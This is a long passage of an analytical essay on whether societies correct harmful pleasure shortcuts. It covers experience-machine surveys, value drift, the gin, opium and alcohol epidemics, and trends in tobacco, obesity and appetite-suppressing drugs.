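Experiments on rats and records of addiction show what happens once a reward is available, but they provide little evidence about whether people think a life of pure pleasure would be worth having. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised that question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you could come out briefly to choose your next experiences. Nozick thought people would refuse because they want to do things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with a reality that nobody designed for them.

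If Nozick is right that people would refuse to enter the machine, pleasant experience can't be all that they value. Critics replied that people might refuse because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer how things are now just because they are that way. Nozick's readers all start from a life outside the machine.

De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, turned the question round. He told 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could now stay or leave. The students read one of three versions, 24 to each:

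| What the student learned about their real life | Would stay in the machine | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

About half stayed in the machine even when they could leave for the artist's life, apparently because the life in the machine was the one they knew. Nearly everyone should have left for the artist's life if they cared only about comfort, and most should have left even for prison if they cared about reality above all. The preference for a familiar life may not be a mistake, since someone who leaves also loses every friend and relative they remember, and attachment to particular people is a reason to stay even if those people turn out to be simulated.

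Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, gave students in New Zealand a scenario close to Nozick's original, and 84 per cent refused to enter the machine. Some gave reasons that the scenario had ruled out, such as the risk that the machine would break down. He then wrote a version meant to avoid such objections and to make neither option the status quo. In it, a stranger learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and that most of his best times were in the machine. Students had to say which life would be better for him from now on, and their answers divided almost evenly.

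People's willingness to accept artificial pleasure also depends on how it is delivered. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, found that 29 per cent of participants would plug into the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill with similar effects. A large majority would take a pill that improved their general functioning. Since a pill is familiar and lets people stay active among others, some of the resistance to the machine must be resistance to tanks and electrodes. Most real hedonic shortcuts resemble the pill more than the machine.

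A rough calculation suggests how much of the refusal is inertia. Let *s* be the share of people who keep whatever life they have, and *p* the share of everyone else who choose reality. Taking Weijers's figure for refusing to enter and De Brigard's for leaving when they knew nothing about their real life:

refuse to enter: s + (1 − s) × p = 0.84

choose to leave: (1 − s) × p = 0.54

The difference between the two lines gives *s* = 0.30, which makes *p* about 0.77. On these numbers, three people in ten stay wherever they are, and about three-quarters of the others prefer reality. With only 24 answers, De Brigard's 54 per cent could easily be off by 20 points in either direction, but *p* would still lie between 0.68 and 0.82. Using the 71 per cent who refused in Hindriks and Douven's survey lowers *p* to 0.65.

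The calculation mixes different samples and wordings, and Weijers's even split over the stranger suggests less attachment to reality than the calculation does. People may care more about truth in their own lives than in a stranger's. Many people seem to value something besides pleasant experience, but fewer than Nozick's story suggests. Most of the participants were also students answering a question about a device that doesn't exist, so they faced no real temptation. Their answers may be sincere and still not predict what they would do, as with the smokers who expected to quit within five years.

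### Why someone with goals would decline

Tomasik explains the refusal with the example of a parent who turns down perfect bliss because the children would go uncared for. The same parent would refuse a machine that only made the whole family seem happy. The parent would have no complaint once inside, but makes the choice beforehand, while still able to tell a happy family from one that only seems happy.

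His formula for a parent's motives gives full weight to the parent's own happiness and half to each child's. It implies that caring about others protects people from a shortcut only if the shortcut harms those others enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent's happiness is 5 out of 10 and each of two children is at 8. The total is 5 + 4 + 4 = 13. In the machine the parent rises to 10, but the neglected children fall to 2, so the total is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 and the parent declines. If the children fell only to 4, the total would be 14 and the parent would accept.

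The protection weakens further if everyone can plug in, as Nozick's story allows, because nobody has to stay outside to look after the rest. With the parent and both children at 10, the total is 20, and a parent who cares only about the family's happiness should welcome the machine. Anyone who still refuses must value something besides happiness, such as knowledge or real achievement. Tomasik thinks people do value such things, and many survey answers support this, but a shared shortcut is still harder to resist than a private one.

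Simpler creatures lack this defence. An animal that learns only from reward has no model of the world to check the feeling against, so Tomasik thinks boredom and diminishing returns have to protect it, or it could repeat one rewarding act until it died of exhaustion. Olds's hypothalamic electrodes seem to have bypassed that protection. People have a further protection because they can't make themselves believe something by will alone, which makes a lover's affection harder to fake than a sweet taste. They can still choose influences that will change their beliefs, as when someone reads a favourite partisan news source to stop believing a worrying fact. Tomasik calls his argument speculative, and it assumes that the part of a person that understands the machine also makes the decision, which is often untrue in addiction.

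### The hedonists' defence

In HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, the hedonist philosopher David Pearce calls the self-stimulating rat a misleading picture of what lasting happiness could be. He hopes genetic engineering will one day replace suffering with "gradients" of well-being. People would still feel better or worse as events changed, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

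This would not necessarily be wireheading by the definition used here. Someone's mood could range from 6 to 10 instead of from −5 to 5 and still track what happened, rising when a friendship went well and falling when it didn't. A device that held the mood at 10 regardless would break that connection, and the person might then neglect the friendship. Fear and pain may be harder to replace in this way, since nobody knows whether a slight dip in bliss would make someone pull their hand off a hot stove fast enough.

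Pearce's evidence is weaker than his distinction. He claims that only depressed or deeply unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively, but gives no source. Portenoy's patient doesn't contradict him, because she had chronic pain, but one suffering patient can't show that contented people would be safe. He also says that stimulating the pleasure centres never becomes boring, which is true of only some of Olds's electrode sites. His better point is that a treatment can restore interest in life. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes a rat working for stimulation as a mirror image of a depressed patient, who struggles to pursue anything. Researchers are studying whether stimulating the same pathway can relieve depression when other treatments fail.

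In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) accepts that most attempts to be happy all the time would go badly, and explains why. Drugs cause tolerance and withdrawal, which leave the user feeling worse than before. Electrodes may avoid this but can trap people in a single kind of pleasure, which also reinforces whatever they are doing at the time. He gives the example of people on methamphetamine who repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. He also warns that in a ruthless enough economy, people who stopped caring how life felt could outcompete everyone else, and he counts a world full of them as a failure too.

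Gómez-Emilsson's alternative is a cycle in which each kind of well-being would make itself harder to continue and the next one easier to reach. Energetic enthusiasm in the morning would lead to creative or spiritual absorption in the afternoon and deep relaxation at night, and rest would restore the enthusiasm. A person built this way would have no reason to keep seeking the same pleasure. He adds that, to last, they would also need an accurate picture of the world and something useful to offer other people.

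Nobody has built such a mind, and the couple he uses to illustrate it are imaginary. The nearest thing to data in his essay is a record of moods reported by hundreds of thousands of social network users. People who described themselves as "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in good moods for unusually long, but fortunate circumstances could explain this correlation. Still, the defence succeeds against the view that lasting pleasure must be empty. It is a much weaker defence of the products people actually use, because a company that earns money from the time customers spend has little reason to design an experience that makes them want to do something else.

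### A culture that changes in small steps

People with decent alternatives mostly do not behave like the rats that starved for a reward, even when the reward is heroin. This makes a wireheading culture of that kind unlikely. But the experiments gave each individual a single choice, so they do not show how a culture changes through many choices, each of which affects the next.

Small steps become dangerous if they change the weights by which the parent in the example judges them. If the weights stayed the same and the parent approved each step, the steps together would also be an improvement by those weights. In the table, five invented steps add up to exactly the machine that the parent refused, with the parent gaining 5 points and each child losing 6. After each step, the parent is a little more used to living this way and gives each child slightly less weight.

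| Step | Parent gains | Each child loses | Weight on each child | Value by the weights at the time | Value by the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.40 | +0.04 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.35 | +0.02 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.30 | +0.04 | −0.6 |

The parent accepts every step, though the whole series is worth −1 by the original weights. This is value drift. A survey taken at each step would show approval every time, while a survey about the whole machine, taken at the start, would show refusal. Neither would show whether the weights were going to shift, and none of the studies of the machine followed the same people long enough to find out.

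About half of De Brigard's students chose to stay in a machine they had never agreed to enter, because they judged from inside the life they had. A generation born after the fifth step of such a series might be in a similar position. Its contentment would be poor evidence that the steps had been either good or corrupting, since people cling to the life they have whether or not it is better than the old one.

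Individual choices are least informative about whether alternatives will be available. Venniro's rats could choose company over heroin because researchers always provided another rat behind the door, and that rat had no lever to make a choice of its own. In a culture, the people whose company might draw someone away from a shortcut are deciding at the same time whether to be available.

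## Historical cases: gin, opium and alcohol

Several countries have gone through something close to a century-long experiment in giving a whole population a cheap new drug. England had a gin craze from about 1720 to 1751. Opium smoking spread through China in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and lasted until the 1950s. Americans around 1830 drank about three times as much alcohol as they do now. In each country people became alarmed and consumption eventually fell. To count as a correction, the response must have caused the fall, and harm must also have fallen and stayed down without the response imposing too great a burden.

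### Gin in England

Gin came from the Netherlands. According to popular lore, repeated in HeinOnline's *The Sad, Drunken Saga of the 18th Century Gin Craze* (2023), English soldiers brought the taste home. Gin became cheap because Parliament wanted people to distil it. After the Dutch prince William of Orange took the English throne in 1689, England lost about two million gallons of French brandy a year, and Parliament loosened the rules on distilling, according to History Today's *End of the Gin Craze*. A University of Victoria handout adds that England had a glut of grain and that William owed his throne to the landowners who grew it.

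Taxes on beer rose while taxes on spirits stayed low, according to Andrew Hanham's *The Gin Acts, 1729-51* (Wigan Local History). Gin sellers, unlike alehouse keepers, needed no licence. In 1726 magistrates reported at least 6,000 places selling spirits in London's parishes, or roughly one for every hundred people.

Tax receipts suggest that drinkers were switching from beer to gin, which would make gin a close substitute for beer in the terms of the ten-hour example. British History Online's *The second Parliament of George II* records a 1736 debate in which a speaker compared receipts from 1725 and 1729. Over that period, receipts from home-made spirits rose by 18 per cent, to £104,373, while those from beer and ale fell by 12 per cent, to £963,763.

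Campaigners made the problem sound even larger. The clergyman Thomas Wilson claimed that gin affected about 400,000 people, nearly two-thirds of London. *Faith in Numbers* (2011) notes that Wilson obliquely conceded in a later preface that the true number might be half that, but left the original figure in the text.

Parliament passed eight gin laws in 22 years. The four main ones differed greatly in how much they asked of a seller. Suppose that an unlicensed seller paid £10 for each conviction, an invented figure. Ignoring the duty on the gin itself, a licence was worth buying only if the seller expected at least this many convictions a year:

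| Act | Annual licence | Duty on spirits | Convictions a year that would justify a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1729 | £20 | 5 shillings a gallon | 2 |
| 1736 | £50 | 20 shillings a gallon | 5 |
| 1743 | £1 | lower than in 1736 | 0.1 |
| 1751 | £2 | moderately higher | 0.2 |

The harshest law was the easiest to ignore because few sellers could expect five convictions a year. The 1729 act had already failed, as distillers evaded it with a new spirit that people called "Parliament brandy", and landowners who sold grain to distilleries got the act repealed in 1733. One supporter of the act had hoped distillers would export more gin to France and Spain, where he thought it would kill more people than the Duke of Marlborough had.

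The act of 1736 was meant to be "in its nature a prohibition", a phrase from the period that Nicholls quotes in *A new kind of drunkenness*. Only two people ever bought the £50 licence. The government paid informers £5 to report illegal sellers, and mobs beat many informers and killed some, according to *The Gin Craze* (2003), a New York Times review of two histories. Prosecutions rose sharply in 1738 until the riots were under control, and then magistrates mostly stopped enforcing the act. In 1743 Parliament needed money for a war and replaced the act with one that made it cheap to sell gin legally.

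The 1751 act seems to have worked. By Hanham's figures, gin consumption fell from 8.5 million gallons that year to 5.9 million in 1752 and 2.1 million in 1760. History Hit's *What Was the Gin Craze?* gives 7 million gallons for 1751 and 4.25 million for 1752. In both sets of figures, consumption fell by about a third or more in one year.

Warner, Her and colleagues (2001), in *Can legislation prevent debauchery?*, analysed consumption from 1700 to 1771 alongside wages and taxes, and found that each of three major gin acts reduced drinking only briefly. They say this was true even of the 1751 act, which "succeeded by accident rather than by design". If so, the sharp fall in 1752 is poor evidence that the act had a lasting effect.

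Historians have suggested several causes for the fall in gin drinking, some of them accidental. History Hit attributes it to more expensive grain, which lowered wages and raised food prices. Hanham gives the act some credit but also points to falling beer prices. When the harvest failed in 1757, the government feared food riots and banned the sale of grain to distillers. The ban may well have reduced drinking more than the gin acts did, but its purpose was to save grain for bread. According to Washington Monthly's review of his book, the historian Patrick Dillon credits better-designed taxes and a growing middle class that preferred saving to drinking.

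Warner and colleagues also found that drinking declined only after large numbers of people had experienced its worse effects. This fits Graham's idea that everyone else learns from the first victims, but the order of events doesn't show why drinking declined. People may have become cautious after watching a neighbour die of gin, or they may have run out of money.

It is unclear how much harm gin caused. Low prices started the craze, but gin probably worsened existing social unrest rather than causing it. Reformers had feared that gin would leave the country short of workers and soldiers. They worried less once the population began to grow, which it did partly for reasons unrelated to drink, including smallpox inoculation and earlier marriage.

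About 35 years passed between the arrival of affordable English gin in the early 1720s and the distilling ban. Gin became popular again some 80 years later, and campaigns against it resumed. Nicholls (2014) describes another long decline in British drinking, from 1910 to 1960, which later generations reversed.

### Opium in China

In China, opium smoking grew out of tobacco smoking. Tobacco arrived in the 1570s, and people in the south later began to smoke it soaked in opium solution, according to Slovaronline's *Drugs and Drug Consumption*. The government banned the mixture in 1729, the year of England's first gin act, but still allowed opium as a medicine. By the early 1770s people were smoking pure opium. *History of opium in China* estimates that British opium exports to China grew from 15 tons in 1730 to 75 tons in 1773. The emperor banned imports in 1799.

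China had a law against opium before most of the growth in imports. By the late 1830s, merchants were bringing in more than 2,000 tons a year. When Chinese officials destroyed British stocks in 1839, Britain went to war and won. After a second war, China legalised imports, and by the end of the century Chinese farmers were growing far more opium than foreigners sold there. A society can therefore notice a harm and legislate early but still fail to stop it because a stronger power profits from the trade.

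Chinese traders profited too. *Introduction for The Opium Business* describes the Red Society, a group of rural dealers who set out to monopolise the opium trade between the coast and the interior. Its two founders took a share of every sale, and investors under them managed teams of transporters and retailers. The society presented its charges as merchant surcharges, in the same language officials used for taxes.

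Historians disagree about how many people in China smoked opium, mainly because supply records don't show how much each person used. As a hypothetical example, if China consumed 30,000 tonnes a year and every smoker used 10 grams a day, it would have had about 8 million smokers. At 1 gram a day, it would have had about 82 million. The same supply could therefore mean widespread addiction or a common habit of light smoking.

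In *Opium Smoking in Late Imperial China* (1995), the historian Richard Newman argued that many opium smokers smoked lightly. He accepted that some ended up in a pitiable condition, but in a passage that appears on Bookmate, he says what needs explaining is why so many people smoked lightly or not at all when opium was cheap and easy to find. By one modern estimate, as many as half of Chinese men and a quarter of women smoked occasionally, but in 1879 only about one person in a hundred smoked heavily enough to risk addiction. In a population of 400 million, including 240 million adults, that would mean about 4 million heavy smokers among 90 million users, or fewer than one in twenty.

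Frank Dikötter, Lars Laamann and Zhou Xun take a similar view in *Narcotic Culture*. They think missionaries who wanted prohibition exaggerated the damage and later historians repeated their claims. The introduction, on Dikötter's website, cites Newman's finding that opium rarely shortened smokers' lives. It also notes that shops in England sold opium freely and many regular users there stayed healthy into their eighties.

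This is a useful correction to stories of a drugged nation, but smokers in good health may still have been unhappy with the habit. Chinese shops sold large quantities of "anti-opium pills", many of which contained morphine, and the people who bought them presumably wanted to stop smoking. Nobody knows what share of smokers they were, so the size of the self-control problem remains uncertain, even if the damage to health was modest.

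In 1906 the Qing government announced that it would end opium smoking within ten years. Many educated Chinese already saw the habit as a cause of national weakness, so opinion supported the law. Officials had to give up smoking or lose their posts, local governments closed opium dens and registered smokers, and soldiers tore up poppy fields. Britain agreed to cut exports from India by a tenth each year as long as China cut its own crop, and British consuls inspected the provinces to verify the cuts. The crop shrank much faster than most foreigners had expected, and Indian sales for the Chinese market ended in 1913. According to Newman, the international treaties against hard drugs grew out of these efforts to help China.

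The success depended on a government that could enforce the ban. The dynasty fell in 1912, and after 1916 the country split among warlords, who needed money for their armies and raised it from opium. Some fined farmers who did *not* plant poppies, calling the fine a "laziness tax". Within about a decade China was growing opium on a large scale again.

The restrictions also encouraged substitutes. Morphine and heroin were less bulky than opium and didn't smell like a pipe, so they were easier to smuggle and hide. Dikötter and his co-authors argue that prohibition pushed some smokers toward these drugs and toward dirty needles, and that it did more harm than opium had. The decline in opium smoking after 1906 overstates the improvement because it leaves out the drugs people injected.

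China's Communist government banned opium in 1950 and ran a mass campaign against it in 1952. By official figures, the police arrested about 80,000 people that year and courts sentenced several hundred to death. Neighbours and relatives had to report dealers and smokers, and farmers had to grow food instead of poppies. Officials had put the number of users at 20 million in 1949, and within a few years opium had become rare.

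Opium use stayed rare in China for about a quarter of a century. But the government that ran the anti-opium campaign had also taken control of land, trade and travel, so the campaign's own effect is impossible to isolate. Controlling what each farmer planted and who crossed the borders could probably have suppressed the drug without a separate drug policy. When China reopened its economy, heroin came in from the south-west, and by the 2000s the police had registered more than a million drug users.

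### Alcohol in the United States

American drinking peaked in 1830 at an average of about 7 gallons of pure alcohol a year, against about 2.4 today, according to Paste's *The Gin Craze*. Historians usually count only people aged 15 and over in such averages. At 0.6 fluid ounces of alcohol per drink, the peak was about four drinks a day per adult, counting those who never drank. Farmers in the interior had more maize than they could move over bad roads, so they turned it into whiskey, which was cheaper to carry and kept indefinitely.

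Alcohol consumption then fell by more than half in about ten years, without any national law. Temperance societies, which had begun organising on a large scale in the 1820s, asked people to sign pledges, first against spirits and later against all alcohol. They drew on a national religious revival, and some employers stopped giving workers rum or whiskey. This is the clearest case in this section of custom changing before law. Graham suspected that the later evangelical revival worked against drugs in a similar way.

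It is hard to say how much credit the temperance societies deserve. The federal government did not tax spirits between 1817 and 1862, so the usual consumption figures are reconstructions. A depression that began in 1837 also left people with less to spend. Heavy drinkers were the least likely to sign a pledge, although some did, and reformed drunkards became popular speakers. The societies reduced drinking most before they turned to bans. Maine banned alcohol in 1851 and about a dozen states followed, but most of these laws didn't last.

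Consumption crept up again later in the century as beer became popular. National Prohibition ran from 1920 to 1933, and because sales were illegal, nobody recorded how much people drank. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated consumption from deaths, mental illness and crime linked to alcohol. They found that it fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose within several years to 60 to 70 per cent. Consumption was almost the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and returned to roughly its earlier level over the next decade.

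The ban may have been having little effect by the late 1920s, since repeal changed nothing at first. But the slow recovery could also mean that Prohibition had worked, because Becker and Murphy's model predicts that consumption rises gradually when the price falls. A generation that had drunk less in the 1920s would take years to drink as much as its parents had. Repeal also came during the Depression, when people had little money for alcohol.

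Other estimates of Prohibition's effect are lower. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and might have increased it. He suggested that demand may not depend much on price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much because bootleggers paid no taxes. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used death rates from liver disease in each state and estimated that the national ban cut them by 10 to 20 per cent, while state bans had hardly any effect.

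The estimates differ partly because they use different baselines. According to the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, an advocacy piece against drug bans, drinking had been falling since 1910 and reached its lowest point in the slump of 1921. A comparison with the years before the First World War therefore includes some decline that came before Prohibition. Even so, Clark Warburton, who made that comparison at the time, found a drop of only about 20 per cent by 1927–30.

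A cut of 10 to 20 per cent in liver deaths is a larger benefit than many policies achieve. But *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes the ban's harms: adulterated and sometimes poisonous alcohol, large numbers of people in prison, and a law that much of the country openly broke. The article names John Burnham as perhaps the only scholar to have made a serious case that the ban succeeded. After repeal, states licensed and taxed sellers, and some let counties stay dry. Drinking peaked again around 1980, at well under half the 1830 level.

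### Time, means and money

None of the three is a clean correction.

| | Gin in England | Opium in China | Alcohol in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from wide use to a large fall | about 35 years | about 80 years to the first, 120 to the second | about 40 years from the whiskey boom of the 1790s |
| Means | taxes, licences, dear grain | bans, a treaty, then force | pledges and religion; later a national ban |
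| Cost | riots, attacks on informers | executions, mass arrests, harder drugs | little at first; under the ban, prisons and poisonings |
| Relapse | after about 80 years | within a decade, then again in the 1980s | partly within decades, and again after repeal |

The dates of "wide use" are rough, and moving them would change the order. Still, all three delays were longer than the 20 years in the earlier example of a society that keeps up with fast arrivals. There is no sign in these cases that later societies were quicker, but three cases could hardly reveal a trend.

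Force produced the steepest fall in use, while voluntary pledges produced a large fall and imposed much less of a burden. This doesn't show that pledges are the better method, because no foreign power was forcing the sale of whiskey to the Americans who signed them. Pledges also suited alcohol because people drank it in company. Someone who refuses a drink at work is less conspicuous when several colleagues have promised to refuse too, so signing together could help people who drank because their colleagues did. Pledges would do less for somebody who drinks alone.

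In all three countries, bans raised the profit on each illegal sale but left demand largely in place, so they needed constant enforcement. English magistrates lost interest in enforcement once the riots stopped, and China's first ban under the 1906 plan lasted only as long as the state that enforced it. The 1751 gin act was less restrictive and easier to maintain, though it is uncertain how much it contributed to the decline in gin drinking.

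Governments also came to depend on revenue from the products they were supposed to restrain. Walpole's ministry worried that the 1736 Gin Act would reduce its revenue, and Parliament abandoned the act when it needed money for the next war. Opium supplied about a seventh of British India's revenue in its best years and later paid for Chinese warlords' armies. Before the United States introduced an income tax in 1913, taxes on alcohol brought in around a third of federal revenue. The new tax made Prohibition affordable, and the loss of revenue during the Depression became one of the strongest arguments for repeal.

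In these cases the state took a share of the sales, whereas people who argue that markets favour hedonic shortcuts usually treat it as an outsider that might step in. A tax can reduce use, as it does with cigarettes, but it also gives the treasury a reason to prefer a large, stable number of users to a small one. Turchin and Denkenberger's paper on wireheading makes the related point that pleasures with no biological use, such as collective drinking, can become central to social life and support an economy.

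### Cases without an ending

Famous cases such as gin make societies look better at correcting harm than they are, so a fairer test would follow every product introduced in a given period. Between about 1570 and 1720, the English took up tobacco, coffee, tea, chocolate, cheap sugar and cheap spirits. Gin consumption fell within a few decades, but smoking kept growing until the twentieth century, and people still argue about sugar. Charles II tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 but gave up within days, and coffee turned out to be fairly harmless. Gin is the only product on this list whose harm a society curbed in under a century, and laws may not have caused even that decline.

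The timing of laws creates another bias. Parliaments act when alarm is greatest, which tends to be near the peak of consumption. If use rises and then falls, as Warner and colleagues found for gin and for more recent drug scares, a law passed at the peak will appear to work even if it has no effect. Case histories can't show what would have happened without the law, so they can't separate its effect from a decline that would have happened anyway.

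In Russia, alcohol continued to do harm long after the harm was widely known. The state began running taverns in the sixteenth century, and in the nineteenth century vodka often brought in about a third of its revenue. The tsar banned vodka at the start of the First World War, but the Soviet government brought it back in the 1920s because it needed the money. Turchin and Denkenberger, citing work by Khalturina and Korotaev, attribute Russia's exceptionally high death rates in the second half of the twentieth century to alcohol.

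In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev's government cut alcohol production, raised prices and shortened shop hours. Men's life expectancy rose from about 62 years in 1984 to about 65 in 1987, an unusually fast gain. But people distilled their own spirits, sugar vanished from the shops and the state lost much revenue, so the government abandoned the campaign within about three years. By 1994 men's life expectancy had fallen below 58. The collapse of the Soviet economy must explain part of that fall, but it came too late to explain the earlier rise.

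Deaths fell again from the mid-2000s, after the government raised taxes, set a minimum price for vodka and restricted night-time sales. By 2019 male life expectancy was about 68, and Russians were drinking about two-fifths less than in 2003. Rising incomes, better medical care and the newer pastimes that Turchin and Denkenberger mention may also have helped. If the improvement lasts, it will have taken Russia more than four centuries to achieve.

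## Population statistics: tobacco, food, opioids and gambling

Historians can only estimate how many people drank gin or smoked opium. For newer shortcuts, governments survey smokers, weigh samples of the population and register deaths, so it is easier to tell when a habit rose or fell. In the United States, smoking has been falling for sixty years, obesity may have stopped rising recently, overdose deaths have fallen since 2023, and sports betting is still growing.

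### Cigarettes and their successors

Cigarettes were a minor product until James Bonsack patented a machine for rolling them in 1881. American adults smoked an average of about 54 cigarettes in 1900 and more than 4,300 in 1963. Researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 that smokers were much more likely to get lung cancer. The Royal College of Physicians in London warned about smoking in 1962, and the US Surgeon General did so in 1964.

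The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4 per cent in 1965 to 9.9 per cent in 2024 and 9.1 per cent in 2025, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) gives a range of error of 8.6 to 9.7 per cent for the 2025 figure, so chance could explain part of the fall since 2024, but not the decline since 1965.

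Britain followed a similar path, but smoking fell later among women than among men. About 65 per cent of British men smoked cigarettes in 1948 and 51 per cent in 1974, while about 41 per cent of women smoked in both years. Women could read the same evidence as men, so the evidence alone did not determine who stopped. Smoking had become respectable for women more recently and was probably still spreading among them while men were giving up. By 2024, about 10.6 per cent of British adults smoked.

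Fortune (2026) attributes the decline in American smoking to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education campaigns and smoking in public becoming less acceptable. The timing helps a little to separate these causes. Over a quarter of the decline had happened by 1980, when about 33 per cent of adults smoked. Few workplaces or restaurants banned smoking then, and cigarettes had become cheaper in real terms during the 1970s because taxes lagged behind inflation. Changing customs and news of the danger, helped by a ban on broadcast advertising from 1971, probably caused most of the decline in those years. Taxes and indoor bans mattered more later. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces in 1995, and England did so in 2007. This fits Graham's view that customs change before laws do.

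Lung cancer deaths among American men peaked around 1990, about 25 years after smoking did. The usual official estimate is that smoking still kills about 480,000 Americans a year, more than four times as many as drug overdoses killed in their worst year.

Worldwide, the number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, or about one adult in five, according to EMPHNET's *WHO tobacco trends report*. The report also gives the drop of 120 million users since 2010 as "27%", but that must be the fall in the share of adults who use tobacco, since 120 million is only about 9 per cent of the users in 2010. Southeast Asia accounted for over half of the global decline. Tobacco use among men there fell from 70 to 37 per cent in 24 years (UN News, 2025), while American smoking took about 37 years to fall by the same proportion. The two figures cover different products and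 populations, but they suggest that a country can learn from the harm tobacco has done elsewhere before suffering the same harm itself.

Meanwhile, people have taken up other nicotine products. In 2019, 14 per cent of American adults smoked and 4.5 per cent vaped. By 2025, smoking had fallen by about 5 percentage points and vaping had risen by about 2, to the 6.7 per cent that Norris and colleagues report. Some people do both, so one change can't simply be subtracted from the other. The American Lung Association pointed out, however, that total tobacco use stayed the same between 2023 and 2024 while cigarette smoking declined. Nicotine pouches, which users tuck under the lip, have grown faster still. Philip Morris International shipped about 385 million cans of its Zyn brand in the United States in 2023 and about 580 million in 2024.

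Whether these products undo the correction depends on which harms one counts. Smoke causes most of the disease from smoking, so a smoker who switches entirely to vaping probably gains years of life. But switching doesn't help a smoker who wanted to be free of nicotine, and a teenager who would never have smoked is worse off for vaping. WHO (2025) estimates that more than 100 million people vape, including at least 15 million aged 13 to 15.

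Smoking and vaping among American teenagers are a more hopeful case. The share of 12th-graders who had smoked in the previous month fell from more than a third in 1997 to less than 3 per cent in 2024. Vaping among high-school students rose to about 27 per cent in 2019 and fell below 8 per cent by 2024. If the fall in vaping lasts, it will have taken a small fraction of the time that the fall in smoking took.

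### Food and the drugs that reduce appetite

Nobody can give up food, and the spread of cheap, calorie-dense products has no clear starting date, but its main harm, obesity, is easier to track. Doctors usually define obesity as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. About 15 per cent of American adults met that definition in the late 1970s and about 42 per cent in 2017–18. More than a billion people worldwide are now obese.

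People also became less active over those decades, so the rise in weight doesn't prove that new foods made them eat more. Kevin Hall and colleagues tested whether ultra-processed foods make people eat more in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019). These foods are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives that home cooks rarely use. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, with two weeks on ultra-processed meals and two on minimally processed ones, in random order. They could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the meals for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

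The volunteers ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other. They rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so pleasure doesn't explain the extra eating well, just as it doesn't explain drug use well in Robinson and Berridge's account. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, which may have let them take in more before they felt full. The ingredients for the ultra-processed meals were also much cheaper.

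Later trials had mostly similar results, but they complicate the explanation. In 2024 researchers in Tokyo fed nine overweight men each diet for a week and found a larger gap, of about 800 calories a day. A British trial in 2025 gave 55 adults each diet for eight weeks, both following official healthy-eating advice. They lost about 2 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Hall also reported early results from a larger trial in which people ate hardly more than usual on ultra-processed meals that were less dense in calories and had fewer foods combining fat with sugar or salt. If that result holds, "ultra-processed" is too broad a category, and manufacturers could make processed meals that people find easy to stop eating, though they would have little incentive to do so.

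Norms and laws have so far done little to reduce obesity. A World Health Organization consultation warned of a global epidemic in 1997, but the US obesity rate kept rising for about twenty years. The first large effect may have come from semaglutide and similar drugs, which imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In the main trial of semaglutide for weight loss, patients lost about 15 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, against 2 per cent on a placebo. A 15 per cent loss would take someone with a body mass index of 34 to about 29, below the obesity threshold of 30, but someone starting at 40 would still be obese at 34.

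Gallup's surveys put American obesity at 39.9 per cent in 2022 and 37.0 per cent in 2025. By 2025, about 12 per cent of adults had used one of these drugs to lose weight. If three-quarters of those users started out obese and a third of these fell below the threshold, the national rate would drop by 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.33, or about 3 points, which is the whole fall. Both fractions in this estimate are guesses, and Gallup relies on what people say they weigh. The government's measurements, about 40 per cent in 2021–23, are too early to show the drugs' full effect.

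A drug like this lowers the harm without changing the norm, as Tinbergen's sum of motivation and cues shows. Suppose the threshold for buying a snack is 10, and a shopper's appetite contributes 4 and the snack's cues contribute 7. The total is 11, so the shopper buys it. A drug that cuts appetite to 2 lowers the total to 9, so the shopper doesn't. A tax or a rule on advertising would instead reduce the contribution from cues. The drug leaves the snack on the shelf with the same packaging and price, so it still tempts every shopper who isn't taking the drug, including children. The seller could also win back the treated customer by strengthening the cues from 7 to 9.

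People also lose most of the benefit when they stop treatment. A year after the semaglutide trial ended, participants had regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost. In American medical records, nearly two-thirds of users without diabetes stopped treatment within a year. By contrast, teenagers who grow up among non-smokers don't need medication to remain non-smokers.

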